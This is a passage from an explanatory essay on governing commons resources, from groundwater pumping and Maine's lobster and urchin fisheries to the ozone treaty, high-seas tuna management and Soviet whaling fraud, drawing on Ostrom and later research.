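| Agree on a cut | Negotiated the amount and the formula | A ruling if the talks failed |
| Bind everyone | Signed the contract | A judgment that also covered those who refused |
| Monitor pumping | Reported their use and paid two-thirds of the cost | An official watermaster and the rest of the money |
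| Refill the basins | Helped draft the law and plan the district | The power to tax every pumper |

Blomquist and Ostrom (1985), in *Institutional Capacity and the Resolution of a Commons Dilemma*, concluded that the West Basin's solution was neither purely private nor imposed from outside. Their statistical tests on data from about 25 years before the programme and 30 years after it began indicated that the programme had reduced pumping and prevented further seawater damage.

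Helpful public institutions do not guarantee success. Pumpers in California's Mojave Desert had access to the same courts and legislature but failed to solve their problem. Ostrom thought they had started on too large a scale, by trying to organise the whole region before the users of each basin had organised themselves.

### Lobster territories that became law

Maine's lobster fishers began with territories that had no legal standing. The fishers from each harbour treated nearby waters as their own and sometimes destroyed intruders' traps. When mainland fishers moved into the waters around Monhegan Island in the 1990s, both sides lost traps and one of the islanders' boats sank mysteriously.

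The islanders turned to the state. *Capturing the Commons*, a study of how the territories changed, describes the bargain that Swans Island made in 1984 and Monhegan in the 1990s. The islanders accepted much stricter conservation rules than the rest of Maine, and in return state wardens enforced the rules and kept out fishers from other harbours.

A 1995 law divided the whole Maine coast into zones, each with an elected council of licence holders. *Evolution of the Maine Lobster Co-management Law* (Acheson, Stockwell and Wilson, 2000) judged the law a clear success because it let fishers create rules. But self-government did not always produce what officials wanted. *Confounding the Goals of Management* (Acheson, 2001) found that fishers supported trap limits mainly to cut costs and reduce crowding, while managers wanted less fishing, an aim that the fishers' response frustrated.

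New England's fishery for cod and other bottom-dwelling fish did much worse than the lobster fishery. *Rational choice, culture change, and fisheries management in the gulf of Maine* (Acheson, 2002) attributed much of the difference to the lobster industry's success in winning the laws it needed, helped by a conservation ethic that had grown over 70 years. In the other fishery, rules imposed from above, together with biology and technology, had hindered cooperation. The species and equipment differ too much for this comparison to isolate the effect of self-government.

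### Bargaining in the shadow of the state

In *The Role of the State in Governing the Commons*, the political scientist Jane Mansbridge (2014) listed four things governments contribute in cases like these: a threat to impose a solution if the parties cannot agree, relatively neutral information, a place to negotiate enforceable agreements at low cost, and help with monitoring and punishment. She pointed out that all four appear in Ostrom's *Governing the Commons*. Neutral information matters because each party tends to believe the version of the facts that suits it.

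The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf called the effect of the threat the "shadow of hierarchy". People negotiate with one another knowing that a higher authority could decide the matter if they fail. The state's influence is broader than this, since it also includes the courts and official recognition that make self-governance work. A government can have this influence even if it never steps in.

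The threat works only if the parties expect to do worse without a deal. In the West Basin, the city of Inglewood opposed the lawsuit at first because its lawyers thought its long-standing rights would protect it from any cut. It changed its position after California's supreme court upheld the Raymond Basin settlement. Hawthorne still thought it could win, so it had little reason to compromise.

A government can also discourage cooperation by saying that solving the problem is its job. Ostrom expected that users who had not yet organised would then wait for officials to act. The users may also compete to present the facts in their own favour, and those with the most resources are likely to win. Outside penalties can also displace people's own restraint, as they seem to have done among the Colombian villagers in the forest experiment. Mansbridge, in *Why do we need government?*, therefore argued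 for keeping coercion to a minimum and letting citizens help design and monitor it.

### When the state does the damage

Nepal's government turned village forests into open-access forests by nationalising them, and other governments have weakened commons just by failing to recognise them. In a Nova Scotia fishing village that Anthony Davis calls "Port Lameron Harbour", 99 fishers had divided the nearby waters into areas for different kinds of gear. This kept the gear from tangling and was easy to monitor. If an outsider set lines too close, the village's fishers would complain over the radio and imply that they might cut his gear.

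Canada's federal government regarded the whole east coast as open access and began to license fishing. Fishers who feared that officials would later limit licences took out licences they did not need. In Newfoundland the number of registered fishers rose from 15,351 in 1974 to 35,080 in 1980, although by one estimate only 11,197 people were fishing. When officials suddenly froze licences for the nets that Port Lameron's fishers used to catch bait, protests along the coast forced them to back down. Ostrom classed the village's arrangements as fragile because the government did not recognise them. Poor fishers on the coast of Bahia, in Brazil, had their own system of sea tenure, but national law opened the same waters to any Brazilian boat registered in a Brazilian port.

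Governments can also seize the physical works on which a commons depends. In 1739, the Spanish crown took over the dam that supplied Alicante's irrigators and kept it for a century. The farmers then waited another 25 years for the right to choose their own officers. Think Like Commoner's *Reimagining State Power* raises the possibility that commons should avoid the state altogether because modern states try to make a disorderly society fit their administrative categories. But avoiding the state leaves users without protection from outsiders whom the state has licensed.

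### Many centres of decision

In polycentric governance, many decision-making centres are formally independent but take account of one another. The centres may be layers of one system, like the zanjeras and their federation, or separate bodies whose work overlaps. *Deliberative preferences for collective adaptation* (2026) describes such an overlap in the Philippines and Viet Nam, where farmers deal with farmer organisations, irrigation associations and local governments.

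The Los Angeles basins have a court, a watermaster, private associations and several public water districts. None of them runs the whole system, so each has alternatives. In 1966 the district that refilled the West and Central Basins depended on a single supplier, which raised its price. The district arranged to buy treated waste water from another agency. By 1987 this water cost about $8 an acre-foot, compared with $153 from the original supplier. However, so many independent bodies can take years to reach an agreement.

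### How much state is enough?

Communities can clearly make and enforce their own rules without a government's daily supervision, but they may still need a state to escape the commons dilemma. *Institutional Capacity and the Resolution of a Commons Dilemma* examines a model by Lewis and Cowens in which a single breach ends all cooperation for good. Fishers in this model cooperate without any public institutions, but only if they are identical, know everything about the fishery, and can communicate and monitor one another perfectly at no cost. Blomquist and Ostrom thought real users were very unlikely to meet all these conditions, but that courts, associations and official monitors could make up for much of what was missing.

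How much help users need from the state depends on who they are. Ostrom thought that users in a remote place might improve their rules even under an indifferent government, especially if they were few, trusted one another and had similar interests. She strongly doubted that the Los Angeles pumpers could have succeeded without public help, because there were many of them, they were divided, and they knew too little about the basins.

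Every group in these cases lived under a national government, even if it had little to do with that government, so none of the cases shows what happens with no state at all. Mansbridge noted that no state exists at the international level, and argued that problems such as global warming therefore require new institutions to do the state's four jobs.

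## What changes when users can move on, or the resource spans the world?

People who depend on one place, as the villagers Ostrom studied did, have a reason to look after it even without a state behind them, because they will need it again next year. A fishing company that can sail to another coast has much less reason to do so. Nobody can leave the atmosphere, but unlike those villagers, its users number in the billions and live under nearly 200 governments, and they have only one atmosphere on which to try out rules.

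### Bandits who stay and bandits who leave

Mancur Olson contrasted the stationary bandit, who leaves something to people he will rob again, with the roving bandit, who takes everything because the next robber will take whatever he leaves. *Globalization, roving bandits, and marine resources* (Berkes, Hughes and colleagues, 2006) applies the term "roving bandits" to users who exhaust one fishing ground and move to the next. The University of Maine's *Report Examines Threat of “Roving Bandits” to Local Fisheries* adds that better harvesting and transport technology makes the damage worse.

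Suppose a bay holds sea urchins worth 100. A diver can take them all now, or take 10 at the end of each year and let the rest replace them. A diver with sole use of the bay, who could earn 5 per cent a year at a bank, should leave most of the urchins in the water, since 100 in the bank would bring in only 5 a year. But other divers may strip the bay first, or the diver may move away. If p is the chance each year that the diver is still there and still finds urchins, and r is the interest rate, the future harvests are worth

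10p/(1 + r) + 10p²/(1 + r)² + … = 10p/(1 + r − p).

| Yearly chance of still benefiting | Value today of the future harvests |
|---|---|
| 100% | 200 |
| 95% | 95 |
| 90% | 60 |
| 50% | 9 |
| 0% | 0 |

Stripping the bay brings in 100 at once, so even a diver who is 95 per cent sure of next year's harvest gains slightly by stripping it. A user who will not return has no chance of that harvest (p is zero), so the bay's future harvests are worth nothing to them, however willing they are to wait for money.

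Now suppose there are ten such bays, and a boat strips one a year and spends 20 on each move. It earns 820 in ten years, and then nothing. Ten resident divers who each took 10 a year would earn 1,000 in total in that time and still have ten full bays. A single owner of all ten bays would conserve them too. The boat strips them because it cannot keep other boats out of any bay it spares.

Moving around is therefore harmless if the users come back and can keep others out. Mongolian herders travel long distances between seasonal pastures that they hold as groups. *Revisiting the Commons* (Ostrom, Burger and colleagues, 1999) cites a comparison of one grassland zone across three countries. About a tenth of the Mongolian part had degraded, compared with more than a third of the Chinese part and three-quarters of the Russian part. The Chinese and Russian governments had settled herders on state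 collectives, and China had later divided its pasture among households. The countries also differ in other ways, so the figures cannot show how much of the gap is due to property rights.

### Sea urchins, one coast after another

Sea urchin roe is a delicacy in Japan. After Japan's own urchin stocks collapsed in the mid-1970s, its buyers looked further and further away. Johnson, Wilson and colleagues, in *Competition, cooperation, and learning in the marine commons*, reproduce the sequence Berkes and colleagues charted: Korea, Washington and Oregon, Baja California, California, Chile, Alaska and British Columbia, Russia, and finally the north-west Atlantic. The buyers reached Maine in 1987. The state had recorded no urchin landings in the previous two years, and urchins covered large areas of the shallow seabed.

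| Year | The fishery in Maine | New state rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 1.4 million pounds landed | None |
| 1992 | Boom under way | Harvesters need a permit |
| 1993 | Landings peak at about 42 million pounds | Minimum size and summer closure |
| 1994 | Nearly 3,000 divers and boat operators | No new licences; coast divided into two zones |
| 1996 | 25.8 million pounds landed | Limit on fishing days; council of harvesters and scientists advises the state |
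| 2009 | 1.45 million pounds landed by 411 divers and boat operators | – |

The limit on licences came a year after the peak. Prices rose from about 17 cents a pound in 1987 to $1.12 in 1996, so harvesting could still be profitable as urchins grew scarcer. Recovery was uncertain even where divers had moved on, because kelp grew back on the stripped rock and sheltered large crabs that ate the young urchins.

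Unlike the boat in the example, Maine's urchin divers were local, although the buyers had come from far away. The divers worked their way along the coast from west to east, and Johnson and colleagues think they also moved from one underwater ledge to the next. Any licensed diver in a zone could work any ledge, so a diver who spared one left its urchins for somebody else. The state never set a catch limit or closed an area. This account of the ledges rests on interviews with four harvesters, a buyer and two government scientists, and the team had no landings figures for individual ledges. But it fits the contrast with Maine's lobster fishers, who defended the waters around their own harbours.

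Other species have followed the same pattern. The University of Maine lists sea cucumbers and elvers (young eels) among the state's booms and busts. Anderson and colleagues (2011) studied sea cucumber fisheries worldwide and found that those started in 1990 grew five to six times faster than those started in 1960. New fisheries also opened farther and farther from the main markets in Asia.

Ostrom's villages had decades or centuries to correct their rules, but a small local stock can vanish before anyone notices a problem. Berkes and colleagues therefore wanted restraints in place before buyers arrive. They recommended giving local people rights over the resource, so that they would gain by guarding it, and creating institutions with broad authority and a global view. Both are needed because local divers cannot track a world market and an international body cannot watch every fishing ground.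 *Linkages and multilevel systems for matching governance and ecology* likewise uses roving bandits to argue for managing marine resources at several levels at once.

### What a global commons lacks

In *The Struggle to Govern the Commons*, Dietz, Ostrom and Stern (2003) wrote that a commons is easier to govern when people can monitor the resource and keep outsiders out at low cost, change is moderate, and users meet often, know one another and support enforcement. Few places meet all of these conditions, and the atmosphere meets hardly any. Stern (2011) compared local and global commons in more detail in *Design principles for global commons*.

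| | Local commons | Global commons |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Tens to thousands | Millions to billions |
| Cause of the damage | People deliberately take the resource | Mostly a side effect of travel, industry or waste |
| Who suffers | Mainly the users | Often people elsewhere or not yet born |
| Culture and institutions | Shared | Very varied |
| Recovery | Within a generation | Often longer than a generation |
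| Learning by experience | Practical | Very limited |

The difference in the third row weakens the usual motive for self-government. Törbel's herders would have suffered from their own overgrazing, whereas much of the harm from a power station's emissions falls on people who have no say in running it. Stern adds that many of the largest users are global corporations, which can escape some of the costs by moving to another country or line of business. They can therefore behave like roving bandits even when the resource covers the whole world.

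Slow feedback makes mistakes harder to correct. A village that allows too many cows on its pasture can see the bare patches and cut the number next year, but carbon dioxide emissions keep warming the climate for at least a thousand years. Villages can also learn from a neighbour's failure, whereas Ostrom and colleagues pointed out that "we have only one globe with which to experiment." They also worried that faster economic and technical change makes past lessons less useful, and that global problems affect one another, as climate change affects wildlife.

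Their list includes the way states make decisions. A treaty binds only the governments that accept it, so each can hold out for special treatment. If each of 190 governments independently had a 99 per cent chance of accepting a text, the chance that all would accept it would be only 15 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for ten governments. Water users in Los Angeles's West Basin avoided this problem because their contract needed agreement from the holders of only 80 per cent of the rights, and a court could then bind the rest.

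### What Stern kept, changed and added

Stern concluded that most of Ostrom's principles still apply to global resources but are harder to put into practice. The exception is clear boundaries, since nobody can draw a useful line around the users of the atmosphere. He thought rules might still fit ecological conditions. For example, because carbon dioxide lasts so long, a government could set a total budget for about 40 years of emissions instead of a target for a single future year.

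He reworded three of the other principles. Billions of people cannot all help write the rules, so he asked for meaningful participation by the range of people with an interest or at risk. Monitors should answer to that wider group and be independent of the heaviest users, who know most about their own use but gain by under-reporting it. Higher authorities should leave local groups alone but also delegate power where it is needed and supply knowledge and money, because a household or a small town may not know which measures would do most good.

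Stern also warned that local autonomy can do harm at this scale. A village that makes its own rules bears most of the consequences, but a country can get richer by exporting its pollution, so its freedom to set its own rules may need limits.

His four additions concern knowledge and change:

- Invest in science, partly with money from people other than the resource's users.
- Bring scientists together with affected groups when making rules, because each side will otherwise choose the interpretation that suits it.
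- Plan from the start to revise the institutions.
- Combine several kinds of institution, such as governments, markets and voluntary bodies.

He offered these principles for the risks of emerging technologies as well as for natural resources, a category that would now include AI.

Canada's northern cod fishery shows why more science is not enough by itself. According to Dietz and colleagues, government scientists treated several distinct populations as one stock and relied on catch data from offshore boats. Inshore fishers were catching smaller and smaller fish and doubted the official estimates, but the government set generous catch limits and the fishery collapsed.

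### Why the ozone treaty held

The ozone layer shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In the 1970s scientists discovered that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, were damaging it. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to phase out such chemicals, in 1987. Until then the main ozone-depleting chemicals had been building up in the air faster than carbon dioxide. Dietz and colleagues report that the increase slowed by the early 1990s and then appeared to stop, while climate agreements had not yet affected greenhouse gases. *Governing the Invisible Commons* predicts that ozone will return to its normal range towards the end of this century.

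The treaty restricted trade in the chemicals, and in some products containing them, between members and outsiders. Such a rule can change a government's choice. Suppose 100 countries are deciding whether to join, joining costs each country 10, and each member's refusal to trade costs an outsider 0.25. With 20 members, an outsider loses 5 in trade, so it stays out. With 60 members, it loses 15, so it joins. Once membership passes 40, staying out costs more than joining, and each new member widens the gap. Members also have a reason to keep the restriction, because without it factories could move to countries outside the treaty.

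A poor country might find joining more expensive. If its cost is 30, it would still stay out, because even 99 members refusing to trade with it would cost it less than 25. A payment of 6 from the members would make joining the cheaper choice. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the members agreed to create a fund to cover those countries' additional costs. China and India joined soon afterwards. Fleischman, Ban and colleagues (2014), in *Governing large-scale social-ecological systems*, found that sharing costs between rich and poor countries had broken a stalemate in the negotiations.

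They also found that compliance was high even though members had never used the treaty's trade sanctions. This is consistent with the example, since a threat that works need not be carried out, but it is equally consistent with governments complying because compliance was cheap. Chemical companies had found substitutes for CFCs, and one of the largest, DuPont, played a major part in the early negotiations. Scientists had also agreed on the problem and pressed for action. With only one treaty to study, researchers cannot separate these causes.

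Climate policy lacks most of these advantages. Almost every industry burns fossil fuels, so a ban on trade in goods made with them would cover most of world trade and badly hurt the countries that imposed it. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each government sets its own target and faces no trade penalty for leaving, as the United States has done twice. In January 2026, the European Union began the main phase of its charge on the carbon emitted in making imported steel, cement and some other goods. This comes closer to the ozone treaty's approach but covers only a few products.

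### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Fear of a catastrophe might restrain countries in place of a trade penalty. If everyone knows how much pollution would cause a disaster, each country has a strong reason not to push the total past that amount. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this idea in *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012). Players in groups of ten made non-binding pledges, then chose how much money to contribute to prevent a large loss for everyone. Some groups knew exactly how much was needed, while others knew only that the amount lay within a wide range.

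In a simplified version, ten players each lose 30 if their total contributions fall short, and each unit contributed costs the giver 1. Suppose first that they need exactly 150 units and agree to give 15 each. A player who gives 14 saves 1 but causes a disaster and loses 30, so nobody who expects the others to keep the agreement has a reason to break it.

Now suppose that the required total is equally likely to be any whole number from 101 to 200. If each player gives 20, the group is certain to avoid disaster, and everyone pays 20 instead of losing 30. But a player who gives 19 saves 1 and raises the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. The added risk costs that player 0.3 on average and the whole group 3. Each player therefore gains by giving a little less, and the commons dilemma returns.

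Barrett and Dannenberg's players behaved much as this reasoning predicts. Most groups that knew the danger point avoided it, while groups facing the wide range almost always failed. Uncertainty about the disaster's severity made little difference. In a second experiment, *Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), cooperation often survived when the range was narrow. In the simplified version, with a range of only ten possible totals, one missing unit would raise the chance of disaster by ten percentage points. The expected loss of 3 would then exceed the saving of 1.

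Better science can therefore help cooperation, but only if it narrows the range of possible totals enough. Cutting the possible totals from 100 to 50 would still leave each player better off giving less. The players were students risking small sums, without the long relationships or side deals of real diplomacy. Still, their pledges did not keep them from losing money, whereas players in Ostrom's token game, who knew exactly what each choice would earn, achieved a great deal by talking.

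### Can cooperation be built from below?

*Design Principles for Local and Global Commons* gives reasons for applying research on villages to international problems: the underlying dilemma has the same logic at both levels, and a global agreement that makes local cooperation impossible is unlikely to last. Ostrom went further in *Polycentric Systems for Coping with Collective Action and Global Environmental Change* (2010), where she argued that nobody should wait for a single worldwide climate treaty, because cities, companies and households also decide how much fuel to burn. They often benefit from burning less, through lower bills or cleaner air for example, and others can learn from their attempts. She acknowledged that some would free-ride and that polluting industries might move to places with weaker rules.

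Ostrom's argument for local climate action is strongest where the local benefits cover the cost. Suppose a city can spend 100 on cleaner buses that would save it 110 in fuel and hospital bills. It should buy them whatever the rest of the world does. If the saving is only 70, and people elsewhere would gain 60 from the lower emissions, the buses are worth buying for the world as a whole, but the city loses 30 on them. Somebody must then pay the city, compel it or persuade it that others will make similar sacrifices. Local action can start without a treaty, but it has not been enough to stop carbon dioxide from accumulating.

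Fleischman and colleagues looked for Ostrom's principles in five large systems. They judged that the ozone treaty, the clean-up of the Rhine and Australia's Great Barrier Reef Marine Park had partly succeeded, and that Indonesia's forests and the Atlantic bluefin tuna fishery had kept declining. The table sets their results beside Stern's opinions. A case could support a principle because the principle helped or because its absence did harm.

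| Ostrom's principle | Does it apply globally, according to Stern? | Cases supporting it, out of five |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries | No | 5 |
| 2. Rules that fit the place | Possibly | 4 for local fit, 3 for fair shares |
| 3. A say in the rules | Yes, reworded | 2 |
| 4. Monitoring | Yes, reworded | 5 for watching the resource, 0 for monitors who answer to users |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | Yes | 4 |
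| 6. Conflict resolution | Yes | 4 |
| 7. A recognised right to organise | Yes, reworded | 1 |
| 8. Nested enterprises | Yes | 2 |

The disagreement about boundaries is smaller than it looks. Stern meant boundaries around the resource and everyone who uses it. A treaty can still draw a clear line between members and outsiders, as the ozone treaty did, and its trade rules made that line matter in practice.

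Some of the scores are generous. Four of the five cases supported some kind of sanction, but the team found no specific evidence in any of the five that graduated penalties had affected the result. The team also counted ordinary courts and treaty negotiations as conflict resolution, though they are neither quick nor cheap. They chose the cases partly because they knew them well, and presented the findings as ideas for further research.

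The Rhine is the most useful comparison because it includes a success and a failure under the same governments. Eight countries share the river's basin. Upstream and downstream states agreed to divide the cost of cleaning it, and large factories reported their own discharges and faced penalties for breaking the rules. By the 1990s the concentrations of several pollutants had fallen to half their 1960s levels. Nobody monitored or penalised farmers in the same way, and pollution from farmland remained a problem. The difference is evidence that monitoring and sanctions work, although a chemical is also much easier to trace to a factory pipe than to a field.

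On the Great Barrier Reef, the government consulted fishers but made the decision itself. In 2004 it enlarged the no-fishing zones from 4 to 34 per cent of the park, and it paid businesses that depended on fishing more than A$250 million in compensation. Stocks of the fished species recovered, but the coral continued to decline because of climate change and pollution from the land, which the park's managers could not control.

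Ostrom expected villagers who relied on a forest or canal to take more care of it. In large systems, Fleischman and colleagues found that economic dependence on the resource encouraged overuse in four of their five cases, often because governments defended the industries that profited from it.

In *Ostrom, Hardin and the Commons* (2014), Eduardo Araral accepted Ostrom's criticism of Hardin for small commons under local control, but thought Hardin was probably right about national, regional and global ones. Fleischman and colleagues replied that their five cases directly contradicted the claim that the design principles do not work at large scales.

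The evidence from Fleischman and colleagues answers only part of Araral's objection. Boundaries and monitoring of the resource mattered in the large systems, which his argument would not suggest. But the principles at the centre of self-government had the least support: monitors who answer to users, a right to organise and a say in the rules. In the three partial successes, governments and their agencies did most of what villagers had done for themselves, often under pressure from scientists and campaigners. Fleischman and colleagues accepted that bottom-up organisation may be difficult or even impossible in large systems, and said that five cases were too few to decide.

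## How have states done at sharing fish and whales?

No government rules the high seas, the waters more than 200 nautical miles from any coast, so states can limit fishing and hunting there only by agreeing with one another. A 1911 treaty helped the northern fur seal recover, but whale populations collapsed one after another under the International Whaling Commission. Fisheries agreements have had mixed results, though one tuna population that seemed close to collapse has recovered.

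### How a regional fisheries body works

Governments manage most high-seas fishing through regional fisheries management organisations, which they create by treaty. *Follow the Leader*, a review of these bodies, counts 16 that can make binding rules. One of the largest is the International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT), which has 56 members.

Scientists estimate the size of each stock and advise how much the fleets can safely catch. The members then set a total limit and, if they can agree, divide it into national quotas. ICCAT normally decides by consensus, so one determined member can block a measure. A member can also exempt itself from a decision by lodging a formal objection.

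Enforcement mostly falls to the flag state, the country where a vessel is registered. A patrol that finds a foreign boat breaking the rules on the high seas can usually only report it to its flag state, which may have little interest in punishing it. ICCAT has a joint inspection scheme for bluefin tuna and swordfish, but in November 2026 the conservation groups Oceana, The Pew Charitable Trusts and WWF were still asking it to agree on a wider one (*Call for the ICCAT to support stronger transparency and anti-IUU measures*, 2026).

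A country that never joins a regional fishing body has even more freedom. A 1995 United Nations agreement requires fishing countries to join the body or follow its rules, but it binds only governments that have accepted it, so a shipowner can avoid it by registering a boat in a country that hasn't.

Outsiders who do join can also weaken the members' reason to limit their catch. Suppose ten countries each give up fish worth 60 so that a stock can recover, and each expects to gain 100 later. If ten newcomers join once the stock has recovered and everyone takes an equal share, each original member gets only 50, which is less than it gave up.

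Requiring consensus slows agreement. ICCAT bans shark finning, in which crews cut off a shark's fins and throw the body overboard. The ban is easiest to enforce if boats must land sharks with their fins still attached. The Shark League, a coalition of conservation groups, reports in *Atlantic Tuna Commission Takes Inadequate Wait-and-See Approach to Shark Conservation* (2026) that most members came to support this rule, but Japan repeatedly blocked it during the eighteen-year campaign for it. In November 2026 the members agreed on a compromise that also lets crews cut off the fins and attach them to the bodies with wires, ropes or tags. The European Commission's *EU secures landmark ICCAT agreement to end shark finning* (2026) presents this as a breakthrough, while the Shark League considers the alternatives largely untested. Reporting is also poor. Most members, including four of the ten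 that catch the most sharks, reported no discarded sharks from 2016 to 2024.

At the same meeting, the members again failed to agree on how to divide the yellowfin tuna catch. They have a total limit, but Bylett (2026) reports in *Still no agreement for yellowfin tun allocation* that fleets have exceeded it for 12 years. Without agreed shares, no government has a limit of its own to enforce.

### Rules on paper and fish in the sea

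*Failing the high seas* (Cullis-Suzuki and Pauly, 2010) compared the rules of 18 international bodies with the condition of the animals those bodies managed. It scored the rules against 26 criteria, such as scientific advice and measures against illegal fishing. The average score was 57 per cent. The weakest area, at 43 per cent, was allocation, which covered the treatment of new members and developing countries.

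They then examined 48 stocks managed by 14 of the bodies. A stock earned three points if it was large enough and boats were not catching it too fast, one point if it met only one of these conditions, and none if it met neither. The average score was 49 per cent of the possible points, and 32 of the 48 stocks were depleted or overfished. The Whaling Commission, which they included, scored 63 per cent for its rules and 33 per cent for the condition of its whale stocks.

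In Cullis-Suzuki and Pauly's data, bodies with better rules tended to have healthier stocks, but with only 14 bodies the link was too weak to distinguish from chance. Some of the scores also depended on a single stock. The data therefore don't quite show what Cullis-Suzuki and Pauly concluded, that the two sets of scores are unconnected.

Gabrielle Carmine and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2025 with 16 bodies and 100 questions. The average score for rules was about 46 out of 100, according to Georgetown University's *High Seas at Risk*, and 56 per cent of the target stocks were overexploited or collapsed. Better overall scores were again not linked to healthier stocks. Five individual practices were, including catch cuts after overfishing and bans on transferring fish between ships at sea, according to Mongabay's *Study finds more laggards than leaders among high seas fisheries managers*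 (2025). But if the team tested all 100 practices separately, chance could have produced several of these links.

Other figures are much more favourable, at least for tuna. Down To Earth's *UNOC3* reports that in 2025 the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) judged 87 per cent of the stocks of tuna and similar species sustainable, and that an FAO director credited regional management. Farming News' *FAO releases the most detailed global assessment of marine fish stocks* gives lower FAO figures for migratory sharks (57 per cent) and deep-sea species (29 per cent). ISSF's *97% of Global Tuna Catch Comes from Stocks at Healthy Abundance Levels* (2026) is more favourable still, but ISSF is a foundation with links to the tuna industry, and its figure is a share of the catch, so a few large, healthy stocks can outweigh many small, depleted ones.

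Part of the disagreement comes from the data. Carmine's team used figures from Sea Around Us, a research group that classifies stocks largely by how far catches have fallen from their peak, so a deep quota cut that lets a stock recover can look like a shortage of fish. Assessments that estimate how many fish are in the water show better whether management works, but they exist for fewer stocks.

### How Atlantic bluefin tuna came back

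In 2014, Fleischman and colleagues treated the Atlantic bluefin fishery as a failure, and for most of its history it was one. Fleets caught an estimated 60,000 tonnes in 2007, more than double the quota, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *The Story of Atlantic Bluefin Tuna* (2013). The quota was already well above what scientists advised. An independent review that ICCAT commissioned in 2008 called its policy for the eastern stock "an international disgrace".

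ICCAT then cut the eastern quota from 32,000 tonnes in 2006 to 13,500 in 2010, as Sport Fishing's *Bluefin Tuna’s Amazing Comeback* recounts. Its recovery plan also made the rules easier to enforce. According to MSC's *Recent history of bluefin tuna*, the plan put observers on vessels longer than 15 metres and banned spotter planes and the transfer of fish at sea. The stock recovered, and ICCAT (2025) set the eastern limit for 2026–2028 at 48,403 tonnes a year.

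According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Atlantic Bluefin* (2017), governments finally accepted such deep cuts mainly because of a 2009 proposal to ban international trade in the fish under the treaty on endangered species. Japan ate close to 80 per cent of the catch, so a ban would have closed the main market. Governments rejected the proposal in 2010, but fishing countries had seen that they might face a ban if they did nothing. The threat can't be the whole explanation, because ICCAT had begun its recovery plan and started cutting quotas before 2009. Several good breeding years in the 2000s probably helped.

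ICCAT now sets the bluefin catch limit by applying a formula, which its members agreed on in advance, to new scientific data. This leaves members less to bargain over when the data point to a lower limit. They still have to agree on national shares, and The Log reports that the 2025 deal needed the consent of all 55 members at the time.

About a decade ago, Pacific bluefin tuna had fallen to 2.6 per cent of its historic population, but it has since recovered substantially under a rebuilding plan. In September 2026 the countries that fish in the eastern Pacific adopted a strategy that cuts catches automatically if the stock declines again. De Augustinis (2026), in *Pacific bluefin tuna will get some help*, reports that the countries failed to agree on a similar plan for bigeye, yellowfin and skipjack at the same meeting.

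### Whaling: one quota and a race

Early in the twentieth century, Britain could restrict access to Antarctic whaling because whalers needed sheltered harbours and fresh water to process their catch, and Britain controlled the best sites. Holt's *Sharing the Catches of Whales in the Southern Hemisphere* describes how British officials limited the number of licences and catcher boats and banned the killing of calves and their mothers. In the mid-1920s, Norwegian companies introduced factory ships with a stern ramp for hauling up whales on the open sea, so they no longer needed British harbours. The Antarctic catch rose from 14,000 whales in the 1927–28 season to more than 40,000 three years later.

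In 1946, fifteen nations signed a convention that created the International Whaling Commission. The Commission limited the Antarctic catch to 16,000 "blue whale units" a season. A unit was one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales. The limit covered all these species together, so fleets could keep killing the rarest whales as long as the total stayed within it. Even the Commission's chairman said that 16,000 was "on the high side", according to The Press' *Whaling In Antarctic* (1951).

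The limit also wasn't divided among countries. Whaling stopped for everyone when the total catch reached the limit, so the fleets raced each other. Suppose 20 equal fleets share a limit of 15,000 units, and each catches 750. If one fleet doubles its catching power, its catch rises to 1,429 units and every other fleet's falls to 714. If they all double, each is back to 750 units, but they have paid for twice as many boats and the season is half as long. Something similar happened in the Antarctic, where the season shrank from about four months just after the war to about two by the mid-1950s. Companies with expensive fleets to pay for then resisted lower limits.

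Talks on dividing the catch broke down in 1959, and Norway and the Netherlands left the convention. The Commission suspended its limit for two seasons. For 1961–62, the five Antarctic whaling countries set their own limits, which totalled 17,780 units, above the previous total of 15,000. They agreed on national shares in 1962, and Norway and the Netherlands returned. For 1963–64, Japan had 46 per cent, Norway 28, the Soviet Union 20 and the Netherlands 6.

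The shares removed the reason to race, but few whales were left by then. The Bureau of International Whaling Statistics' *International Whaling Statistics LXIV* (1969) records that the limit was down to 3,200 blue whale units by 1968–69. In 1971 the Commission finally decided to abolish the blue whale unit, though Fitter complained in *USA Gets Tough on Whales* that the next season's quota was again unrealistically high.

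### The catches that the Soviet Union hid

While the members argued over limits, the Soviet Union was ignoring the rules almost completely. Ivashchenko and Clapham, in *Too Much Is Never Enough*, estimate that Soviet fleets killed 534,119 whales and left 178,726 of them out of their reports to the Commission. Underreporting was greatest for some of the species that most needed protection. The table shows some of their figures for the Antarctic from 1946 to 1986.

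| Whales | Soviet Union reported | Soviet fleets killed |
|---|---|---|
| Humpback | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| Southern right | 4 | 3,368 |
| Blue and pygmy blue | 3,651 | 13,035 |
| Sperm | 74,834 | 116,147 |
| Fin | 52,931 | 44,960 |
| All species | 185,768 | 338,336 |

Over-reporting fin whales may have helped to account for meat and oil that really came from protected species, but Ivashchenko and Clapham are unsure of the reason for it.

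Soviet planners set production targets for whaling fleets without regard to how many whales were left. Crews that met the target earned bonuses of 25 to 60 per cent of their salary, and a good year's catch often became the next year's target. In 1966 one Pacific fleet killed 6,006 whales, 4,391 of them illegally, and still missed its target. Soviet inspectors sailed with the fleets, but Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell found in *Soviet Illegal Whaling* that the inspectors mostly helped to meet the targets. They answered to the government that wanted the whales, so they did not provide the kind of monitoring Ostrom's principle calls for.

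The false reports also led the Commission to make worse rules. Soviet fleets in the North Pacific killed large numbers of small female sperm whales but reported them as males. The Commission believed males were being overhunted, so it lowered the minimum length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres to shift hunting towards the smaller females, which were already badly depleted.

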